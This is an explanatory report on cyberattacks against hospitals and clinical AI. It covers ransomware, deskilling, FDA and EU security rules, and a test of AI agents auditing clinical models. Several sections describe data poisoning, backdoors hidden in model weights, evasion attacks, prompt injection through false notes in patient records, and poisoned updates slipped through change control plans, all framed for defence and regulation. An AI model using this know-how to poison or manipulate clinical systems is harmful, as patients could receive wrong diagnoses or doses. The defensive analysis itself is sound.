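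Researchers used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned each examination to be done with or without it. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before the change (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%).

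The 6-point fall has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, HMP Global Learning Network reports, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But differences between patients in the two periods could explain it, because assignment to AI was random only after the change and the adjustment for age and sex may have missed some of those differences. The study had no comparison centre that never adopted AI. It also counted adenomas found over a few months, not cancers missed.

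The study gives reason for concern about relying on AI in general, but it is weak evidence about cyberattacks because a hospital under attack would postpone most routine colonoscopies. Skill loss would matter more in urgent work, such as finding a stroke on a scan at night, but nobody seems to have measured it in such work during an outage.

Hospitals have already experienced an older kind of skill loss. Before the attack, Mississippi's nurses had not kept paper charts for an extended period in nearly 15 years. Some had never done so, so experienced colleagues had to teach them while caring for patients.

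### Cheaper intrusions

AI agents can now find weaknesses in computer systems and exploit them with little human help. Patel and colleagues cite a report that AI helped to identify possible flaws in access controls and audit trails in connection with Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software. Whether this makes hospital attacks more common depends partly on money. An attacker's expected profit from one hospital is roughly

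p × R − c,

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds and the hospital pays, R is the ransom and c is the cost of the attack. Suppose a small hospital would pay $400,000 and p is 5%, so the expected income is $20,000. A gang that spends $50,000 on skilled labour loses money. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, the same hospital becomes worth attacking. Cheaper intrusions would therefore put small hospitals at greater risk, and these often have the least money for defence.

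There is no direct proof yet that this has happened. The near doubling of FBI reports between 2024 and 2025 fits the argument, but the figures do not show how many attackers used AI, and a larger share of victims may have reported attacks. Gangs had already cut costs by renting ransomware to others for a share of the proceeds. Dilworth also describes a Microsoft report that Medusa, the gang that claimed the Mississippi attack, broke in, stole data and deployed ransomware within 24 hours in several cases, though this speed does not show whether the gang used AI.

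Even with AI, gangs still have to negotiate, launder the money and avoid arrest, and defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first. But a hospital gains less from knowing about an old device's flaws if it cannot take the device out of service to repair it. On balance, more attacks seem likely, although the increase may be smaller than the fall in labour costs suggests.

If hospital networks became easier to break into, the laboratory attacks would also become easier to carry out, since an attacker has to enter the network before altering a scan. This would mainly help people who want to harm a particular patient but lack the skill to get in.

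### A decade of recorded attacks

In August 2026, Rahi and colleagues published an analysis of how attackers behave once they target healthcare, using data from 2017 to 2024. They listed the techniques that public databases link to each of 44 hacking groups, malicious programs and campaigns known to have targeted healthcare. This gave 1,214 records of 333 techniques.

Hiding from defenders was the most common purpose, at 15 to 20% of the records each year. Attackers often used genuine accounts, a method linked to 12 of the 44 entries. An intruder using a doctor's stolen password looks like the doctor, so software that searches for known malicious programs finds nothing. The team also found that the main public guide to attack techniques is least helpful for detecting the early steps, before an intruder reaches anything valuable.

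Some of the trends are doubtful. The share of techniques used for gaining entry fell from 9% to zero, but attackers still need a way in. The team dated each technique by when it was documented, and acknowledges that methods that leave few traces are reported less often. The results are more useful as a list of common techniques than as a record of how attacks changed over time.

Rahi and colleagues infer that the same attackers can reach clinical AI with the same methods. For 33 techniques, they took the links between ordinary hacking and attacks on AI from MITRE, which maintains the databases of techniques. They matched the rest themselves by general purpose, which is weaker evidence. Their evidence does not include a recorded attack on a clinical model.

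The inference is still reasonable, because a model in a hospital runs on ordinary computers protected by ordinary passwords. The team points out that the consequences differ. An intruder with a stolen password for the records system can copy data, but one with a password for the system that manages a diagnostic model might change its results, and doctors might notice only that the model had become less reliable. Detecting stolen passwords would help against both intrusions, but it would not detect a model file that someone had poisoned before the hospital downloaded it.

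### Rehearsing for nine days

Most hospitals have downtime procedures for working without computers. The Mississippi hospital had them and had prepared for this situation, yet Kim Barrier, who directs nursing quality there, said the attack showed the need to prepare for large, extended outages. Her colleagues ran up and down stairs for forms and connected computers to printers by cable. The phones had also failed, so the hospital could not reach some of the patients whose care it had interrupted.

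A drill that lasts an hour would not reveal most of these problems. A better one would remove the phones and shared files as well as the records, and continue through a change of shift. It should also remove the AI tools, with staff ranking scans or writing notes by hand, so that managers learn how many extra people they need. Drills can cause mistakes, so rehearsing on one ward at a time limits the risk to patients.

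Staff could also prepare a list of patients who cannot wait. Straw and colleagues' two groups could help them decide who belongs on it, and Mississippi similarly put chemotherapy first during the attack. Staff would have to keep the list on paper or on a computer outside the main network and update it every day.

No study seems to have measured whether drills reduce deaths during attacks. McDill's *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (2026) reports that Neprash is leading a study of rural hospitals and those that serve poorer patients, which aims to identify ways to protect care during an attack. Until its results are published, the case for drills rests mainly on accounts like Mississippi's.

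### Separated networks and offline copies

Separating a hospital's network into parts limits how far an intruder can spread. This may have helped in New Mexico, where officials said the attack reached staff devices but not the core servers, according to EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026). The Mississippi attack, by contrast, reached the patient records. But the attackers also differed. The New Mexico gang, apparently a new group, apologised and offered its decryption keys for free, saying it had not known that the devices helped patients, according to Greig's *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers* (2026).

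In Patel and colleagues' simulation, a connected network gave attackers 56% more access to important devices than a separated one. The simulated hospital had 100 devices in five groups, and the team's settings imply about 200 links between groups in the connected version and 48 in the separated one. The team chose those settings, and most of its members work for MediTechSafe, a company in this field. The simulation supports the idea that separating a network reduces attackers' access, which few engineers would dispute, but it doesn't establish by how much.

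AI tools make it harder to separate hospital systems from one another. A tool that reads scans, laboratory results and notes needs a connection to each, and an intruder can use those connections too. A link that only sends data to the tool is safer than one that also lets the tool change records. Regulators increasingly require security features in new medical devices, but hospitals keep older devices for years, and separation is often the only way to protect them. Cutting links during an attack can also interrupt monitoring or treatment, so clinicians should decide beforehand which links staff may cut without asking.

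Hospitals can guard against the most serious loss by keeping an offline copy of essential records. The copy needs to include each inpatient's current drugs, allergies and recent results, and to be updated several times a day on a computer that staff can use without the network. If that computer is always connected, ransomware may encrypt it too. Greig reports that a US government pilot announced in October 2026 will give rural hospitals physical backup devices after an attack. Such equipment is more useful if the hospital has loaded its own data beforehand.

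Hospitals could keep a copy of an AI tool in the same way. For example, a program that detects bleeding in the brain could run on a computer beside the scanner. Staff would have to keep each copy up to date and test it, which is expensive. A paper score may be enough to predict whether a patient will deteriorate. Nurses can add up points for pulse, breathing and blood pressure by hand, on a form that an attacker cannot encrypt.

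### Practising without AI

Regular sessions without AI might preserve doctors' skills, but could leave some growths undetected. Scimex notes that trials have found AI helps doctors detect more adenomas. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the colonoscopy study, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to skill loss.

An approach with fewer drawbacks is for doctors to record their own reading before the software shows its marks. Patients still benefit from the tool, and the hospital can see whether unaided readings are getting worse. Recording a reading first takes extra time, and nobody has shown that it prevents skill loss. Hospitals that try it should start with urgent work, such as stroke scans, which cannot wait until the computers are working again.

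## How medical device regulators assess attacks on AI

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk medical devices before companies can sell them. Since 2023, the law has required makers to include security evidence in their applications if the device runs software and can connect to the internet. This requirement covers machine-learning components just as it covers other software. The FDA's advice on attacks specific to machine learning is still a draft, but its reviewers already ask about such attacks.

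### Section 524B

Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect the following March. It applies to a "cyber device", which contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that an attacker might exploit. The FDA considers a device able to connect if it has a USB port or a Bluetooth radio, even if the maker never meant it to go online.

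An applicant must submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after the device goes on sale, including a way to handle reports from outside researchers. It must also list the device's software components and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. As part of those processes, it must release patches on a regular schedule for ordinary weaknesses and as soon as possible for critical ones.

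On 3 February 2026, the FDA reissued its detailed guidance on cybersecurity in premarket submissions. *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the update as mainly aligning the text with new quality-management rules. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law.

Many devices reach the market through a 510(k) application, in which the maker shows that its product is as safe and effective as one already on sale. Poor security can defeat that claim. The FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat. If the maker could not supply adequate evidence, the FDA would probably reject the application.

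### Why the FDA rates exploitability

The FDA asks device makers to rate the exploitability of a weakness, meaning how easily an attacker could use it and by what technical means. A weakness that anyone on the internet can reach is more exploitable than one that requires opening the device's case. Like aviation's security assessors, the FDA does not rely on estimates of how often people will attack, which it considers impossible to make from past incidents or models.

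Suppose one reading in ten million triggers a fault in a glucose sensor's software. At 288 readings a day, a patient would encounter the fault about once in 95 years. Among 100,000 users it would occur about three times a day, and the next reading would usually correct the error. A safety engineer could reasonably leave the fault unfixed. But an attacker who works out which reading triggers it could send that reading every five minutes.

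The FDA expects makers to reassess ordinary software faults as possible weaknesses. It also assumes that attacks get easier with time, so if a tester hired by the maker can exploit a weakness before launch, criminals will probably find it easier to do so later. The maker should either plan for the worst case or justify a milder rating for the device's whole life.

Assessing exploitability avoids treating a lack of reported attacks on insulin pumps as proof that they are safe. However, exploitability does not show whether anyone would want to carry out an attack, so it is a poor guide to how much inconvenience patients should accept to prevent one. The FDA partly addresses this by asking manufacturers to check that a security measure does not create a new safety risk. Making a pump stop after every odd reading, for example, would create such a risk.

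### Threat model, development and components

The FDA tells device makers to assume in their threat models that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. A maker therefore cannot dismiss a weakness by pointing to the hospital's firewall. The threat model should also cover the supply chain, manufacturing, maintenance and disposal.

One part of the file covers attacks that could harm many patients at once. The FDA's example is a ward where all the bedside monitors restart at the same time and there are too few nurses to watch every patient.

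The FDA recommends a secure product development framework, a set of processes that reduce weaknesses from design to the end of support. The amount of work should depend on the security risk. A simple thermometer with no connections needs little protection compared with one that supplies readings to an automatic treatment system.

The component list, or software bill of materials, names the maker's own software and any software from others, including free software. For each component, the maker should state whether its developer still maintains it and when support ends. The maker should also report and assess every known weakness. When researchers discover a flaw in a widely used component, hospitals can search these lists to see which of their devices contain it.

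Component lists are much less useful for finding a poisoned model than for finding known software weaknesses. They identify software by details such as supplier, name and version, and the FDA does not ask makers to include training data. Even if a maker lists a pre-trained network, a hidden backdoor will not appear in a public database of weaknesses until someone finds it. The maker would need a separate record of where the weights and data came from.

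### The tests in an application

The FDA recommends that makers submit several kinds of security test, with the original reports from any outside testers.

| Test | What the testers do | What it can miss in a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | Show that each planned protection works | Attacks the maker did not plan for |
| Fuzz testing | Send malformed or unexpected data | Well-formed data that the model misreads |
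| Code analysis and scanning | Look for known flaws and built-in passwords | A backdoor in the weights |
| Penetration testing | Try to break in | Attacks on the model, if testers only attack the software around it |

The FDA recommends that a penetration test report give the testers' expertise and independence, and the scope, methods, duration and findings of the tests. It also recommends repeating security tests after a device is released, for example once a year.

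These tests do not have to include a search for adversarial examples, so a maker could follow the general guidance closely and still not know how small a change to a scan would make its cancer detector fail. That question falls under the guidance on machine learning.

### Draft guidance and CR515

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft published in January 2025, describes what applications for AI devices should contain. According to National Law Review's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025), the threats listed in the draft are data poisoning, evasion, data leakage, overfitting, bias introduced by manipulation, performance drift, and model inversion or theft, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to infer private data or copy the model.

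Several of these also happen without an attacker. A model's accuracy can drift because a hospital buys a new scanner, so a maker that finds drift has to work out whether an attack caused it. The list omits prompt injection, the most direct attack on assistants that read clinical documents.

The FDA still marks the document as a draft that is not for implementation. MedTech Dive reported that the agency put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026, to complete if resources allowed. MedTech Dive also reported that Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said the agency was working through the comments. The fiscal year ended in September, and the security company Blue Goat Cyber still described the document as a draft on 22 October.

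Device makers already have to answer FDA questions about attacks on AI. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, written by lawyers who advise device companies, reports a dramatic increase in questions about topics such as data poisoning. Some concerned products whose only connection was a USB port, which surprised their makers. The firm's clients are not a random sample, but this is the best public evidence of what reviewers ask.

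The other main document is CR515, a report from AAMI, an American standards body for medical technology, on security risks specific to machine learning. It describes 15 types of threat, including poisoned data, evasion, tampering with a model's output and compromised machine-learning libraries. The FDA added CR515 to its list of recognised standards on 19 February 2026, according to Arnett (2026), who edits a magazine for hospital equipment managers.

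Recognition lets makers cite CR515 in their applications but does not oblige them to follow it, though in practice they may have to. Eric Henry, a compliance adviser, told Arnett he had seen the FDA copy text from recognised standards into letters listing an application's deficiencies. He also noted that CR515 went through a lighter review than a full standard and does not explain how makers should fit its advice into their existing design process. Two companies could therefore do very different amounts of testing and both claim to have considered evasion.

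According to Hogan Lovells, the FDA recommends defences that include adversarial training, access controls, watermarking and hashes of training data. These protect against different attacks, so none replaces the others.

### What hospitals can see

Device makers send their test reports to the FDA, but the public usually gets only a short summary of a cleared device. No published survey seems to have counted how many summaries of AI devices report a test against deliberate attack. There is reason to expect few, because researchers who reviewed 15 approved devices had to guess the learning method for about half of them, and a summary that omits the method is unlikely to explain how well the device resists evasion.

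The FDA recommends that makers give customers information such as the component list, network requirements, instructions for secure set-up and the expected end of support. Its examples do not include attack test results. Henry suggests that hospitals ask suppliers for the threat model, the maker's assumptions about input data, and what happens if the model behaves differently after an update. Hospitals could also ask which attacks the maker tried on the model and how often they succeeded. They are most likely to get an answer before they sign the contract.

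### A false glucose reading in the file

The insulin pump example shows how the parts of an application work together. The patient's glucose is 120 mg/dL, an attacker changes the reading to 220, and the pump gives two units of insulin that the patient does not need.

| Part of the file | What the maker considers | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An attacker who can alter or replay messages from the sensor | Identifies it |
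| Risk assessment | Possible death, and how hard it is to get onto the radio link | Shows that the link needs protection |
| Authentication | Proof that each reading is recent and came from the sensor | Stops changes made on the link |
| Range check | Values outside safe limits | None, because 220 is an ordinary reading |
| Component list | Known flaws in the Bluetooth software | Helps if the attacker relies on one |
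| Fuzz testing | Malformed messages | None, because the message is well formed |
| Penetration testing | Attempts to take over the link | Could reveal the weakness before launch |
| Patch plan | Repairs after sale | Limits how long the weakness lasts |

Authentication is the most effective protection here, and the FDA says it is especially important for the link between a glucose monitor and an automated pump. The FDA warns against relying on ordinary error-detecting codes, which catch radio noise but not deliberate changes, because an attacker can calculate a matching code. It also suggests extra protection in case researchers find a flaw in Bluetooth.

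The FDA acknowledges that authentication does not show whether a reading is true, and the range checks it recommends would not reject a reading of 220. The pump therefore still needs its dose limit, which would usually appear in the separate safety assessment.

The FDA expects the maker to transfer security risks into the safety assessment, and this step is easy to do badly. If the safety team considers only sensor faults, it may plan for glucose readings that are wrong by 20 or 30 mg/dL for a short time. An attacker can make readings wrong by 100 mg/dL for hours, and the safety team needs to know how large the error can be to set a suitable limit.

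A dosing app that accepts another company's sensor is harder to secure because the app's maker cannot add authentication to hardware it does not build. The maker could refuse sensors without authentication, but this would leave some patients without a compatible one. It seems better to accept these sensors and limit automatic doses based on their readings to smaller amounts, as long as the patient can confirm a larger dose with a finger-stick test.

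If a neural network predicts the patient's glucose, evasion is also a concern under the draft guidance. The maker could test for this by searching for plausible readings that cause the largest prediction errors, as researchers did with recorded patient data in 2024. The test should also measure how those errors affect the insulin dose.

### Model updates and security patches

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker that regularly retrains its model make significant changes without a new FDA application for each one. In its original application, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year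 2026* lists general guidance on these plans for all devices as a priority.

A software patch that only fixes a security flaw usually needs no new FDA review. The FDA advises manufacturers to be able to release these patches separately from their regular feature updates.

A weakness in the model itself does not fit neatly into either route. Suppose researchers publish a pattern that makes an AI scan reader miss tumours. The maker can fix this by retraining the model on images that contain the pattern, but this may also change its accuracy on ordinary patients. If the change plan covers only retraining on new hospital data, the maker may need a new application. Section 524B requires a fix for a critical weakness as soon as possible, but the FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for the maker's answers.

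Makers could avoid much of this delay by including security retraining in the original plan and setting a minimum accuracy for the new model on clean images. Until the new model is ready, the hospital could switch the tool off or have a second radiologist read the affected scans.

A change plan also gives an attacker a way to poison a model after approval. If the plan allows retraining on data from customers' hospitals, altered records could be used to train the next version without a new FDA review. The plan's testing should therefore check where new data came from and compare the new model's answers with the previous model's, especially for rare groups of patients.

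Even when a maker submits a new version, the security review may be brief. The FDA's guidance lists algorithm changes that keep the same software structure and connections among the changes unlikely to affect security. For these, the maker can submit a shorter file on critical weaknesses and components. Retraining changes a model's weights but not its structure, so a poisoned update could qualify for the shorter file. The FDA says it will still consider known security concerns, but it would be better to exclude retrained models from this category.

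The maker may also need to undo a bad update. The FDA discourages returning to older software because attackers can exploit flaws that a later version fixed. But if a new model turns out to be poisoned, the old one is safer. The FDA's guidance allows such exceptions and suggests that the maker sign a specific authorisation for the downgrade. A device that stores its model separately from its other software could restore the old weights and keep the latest security patches.

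### Software and equipment outside the review

Some software that influences treatment is not legally a device, because Congress excluded certain decision-support programs that advise health professionals and let them independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exclusion does not cover programs that analyse medical images. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that developers can find it hard to tell whether their product counts as a device.

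The exclusion relies on the professional's ability to check the program's reasoning, but an attacker can corrupt the material the professional checks. If an attacker puts a false note in a patient's record, an AI assistant can give wrong advice based on that note while showing the doctor exactly where the advice came from.

General chatbots are mostly outside the review too, because the legal definition of a device depends on what the maker intends the product to do. A company that does not offer its chatbot for diagnosis or treatment usually needs no FDA clearance, even if many patients ask it about their medicines.

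On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper covers agents and the monitoring of underlying models made by other companies, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It suggests that scrutiny could depend on a product's clinical significance and how independently it acts, which would help to separate an assistant that drafts notes from one that places orders. The paper sets no requirements, and comments closed on 19 October.

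Hospitals that build models for their own patients normally don't submit an application to the FDA, so section 524B does not apply to them. Henry told Arnett that the FDA does not typically inspect hospitals either. Hospital staff therefore have to both build and review the models, often with less security expertise than a device company has.

Section 524B also does not apply to equipment that the FDA cleared before the law took effect, unless the maker later applies for approval of a modified version. A scanner cleared in 2022 could stay in use well into the 2030s without a component list. For new devices, the FDA recommends that makers announce when support will end and warn customers that the risk will grow after that.

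### Article 15 and the European standard

The EU's AI Act treats many AI systems in medical devices as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that robustness in the Act concerns accidental errors and faults, while cybersecurity concerns deliberate attempts to change a system's behaviour. A scan blurred by accident therefore falls under robustness, while one altered to fool the software falls under cybersecurity.

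The division between accidental errors and deliberate attacks is clear in principle but hard to apply, because a maker looking at a wrong answer may not know whether anyone caused it. Nolte and colleagues point out that the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act covers both accidental and deliberate threats, yet a certificate under that law can count as evidence of compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act. They also note that the AI Act regulates whole systems, while most research on attacks tests only the model. Testing a whole pump with a dose limit can give very different results from testing only its model.

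Article 15 also refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties". That description may not cover a hospital employee who poisons records they have permission to edit, or a claimant who hides an instruction in a document the insurer asked for. Aviation's definition of an electronic attack has a similar gap.

The AI Act leaves the technical detail to standards. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes its reference, authorities presume that a maker who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. The draft standard prEN 18282, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, covers the cybersecurity part of Article 15. It opened for national comments in May 2026, and its planned publication date is 12 January 2027. The Commission originally asked for the standards by April 2025.

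The draft is more specific about attacks on models than the FDA's general guidance. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. It has separate sections on testing resistance to poisoning and on adversarial testing, in which the maker has to consider what the attacker knows. It also covers acceptance criteria, which a regulator needs to decide whether a test result is good enough. It has only about a page on threats to generative models, including language models.

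A maker can use a different measure if the recommended one is not reasonably attainable, provided it justifies the choice in its documentation. This flexibility is necessary because no defence against evasion works everywhere, but it could also let a maker excuse a weak result.

The European draft defines cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size of the loss and the probability of an incident. The FDA considers it impossible to estimate that probability from past data, so a company selling in both markets may have to describe the same weakness in two ways. It could base the European probability on how difficult the attack is, but should not use the number of past attacks.

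The AI Act's duties for AI built into products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028, after the postponement that also gave aviation regulators more time. If the standard appears on schedule, makers will have about a year and a half to apply it. Until the duties start, Europe's medical device rules still impose their own security obligations.

### AI agents as security auditors

Adversarial testing takes skills that many hospitals lack. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, tested whether AI agents could do some of it. Each agent received a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions, and had to write and run its own code to audit the model. The models predicted either whether a breast tumour was malignant or whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital.

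In the audit, the agent altered inputs to see how far the model's performance fell, and measured how large a change it took to reverse an answer. It also tried to tell which patients were in the training data, and checked whether the model's stated probabilities matched real outcomes. A formula combined the four results into a score out of 100.

Three AI models each completed 18 audits.

| Agent | Audits fully correct | Total cost |
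|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

The successful agents cost less than a dollar per audit. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, sometimes stopped before writing its report or submitted an empty file. It also made an arithmetic mistake when combining the results. This is more worrying because a hospital with no reference answer might accept the wrong score.

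The task was easier than a real audit. The instructions described each attack step by step, so the agents did not have to decide which attacks mattered, and the clinical models were small and used tables of up to 30 measurements rather than scans or text. The results show that agents can carry out a written test plan, which would still save a hospital much of the work.

The score is a weaker guide to safety. Eniolade designed it, and nobody else has validated it. Resistance to altered inputs counts for 35% of the total, so a model that scores zero on it can still get 65 overall, enough for the label "conditional" instead of "not recommended". One of the breast cancer models scored almost zero on that part but 57 overall. A hospital should look at each result separately and decide in advance which failures would rule a model out.

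Two models that their developer had trained to resist attack lost no performance when the agents altered their inputs. The models may be robust, or the attack may have been too weak to test them. The agents designed the changes using a simpler substitute model, and Eniolade acknowledges that this method may have missed the changes that would do damage. To find out, an auditor could try several stronger attacks, including ones that query the real model directly.
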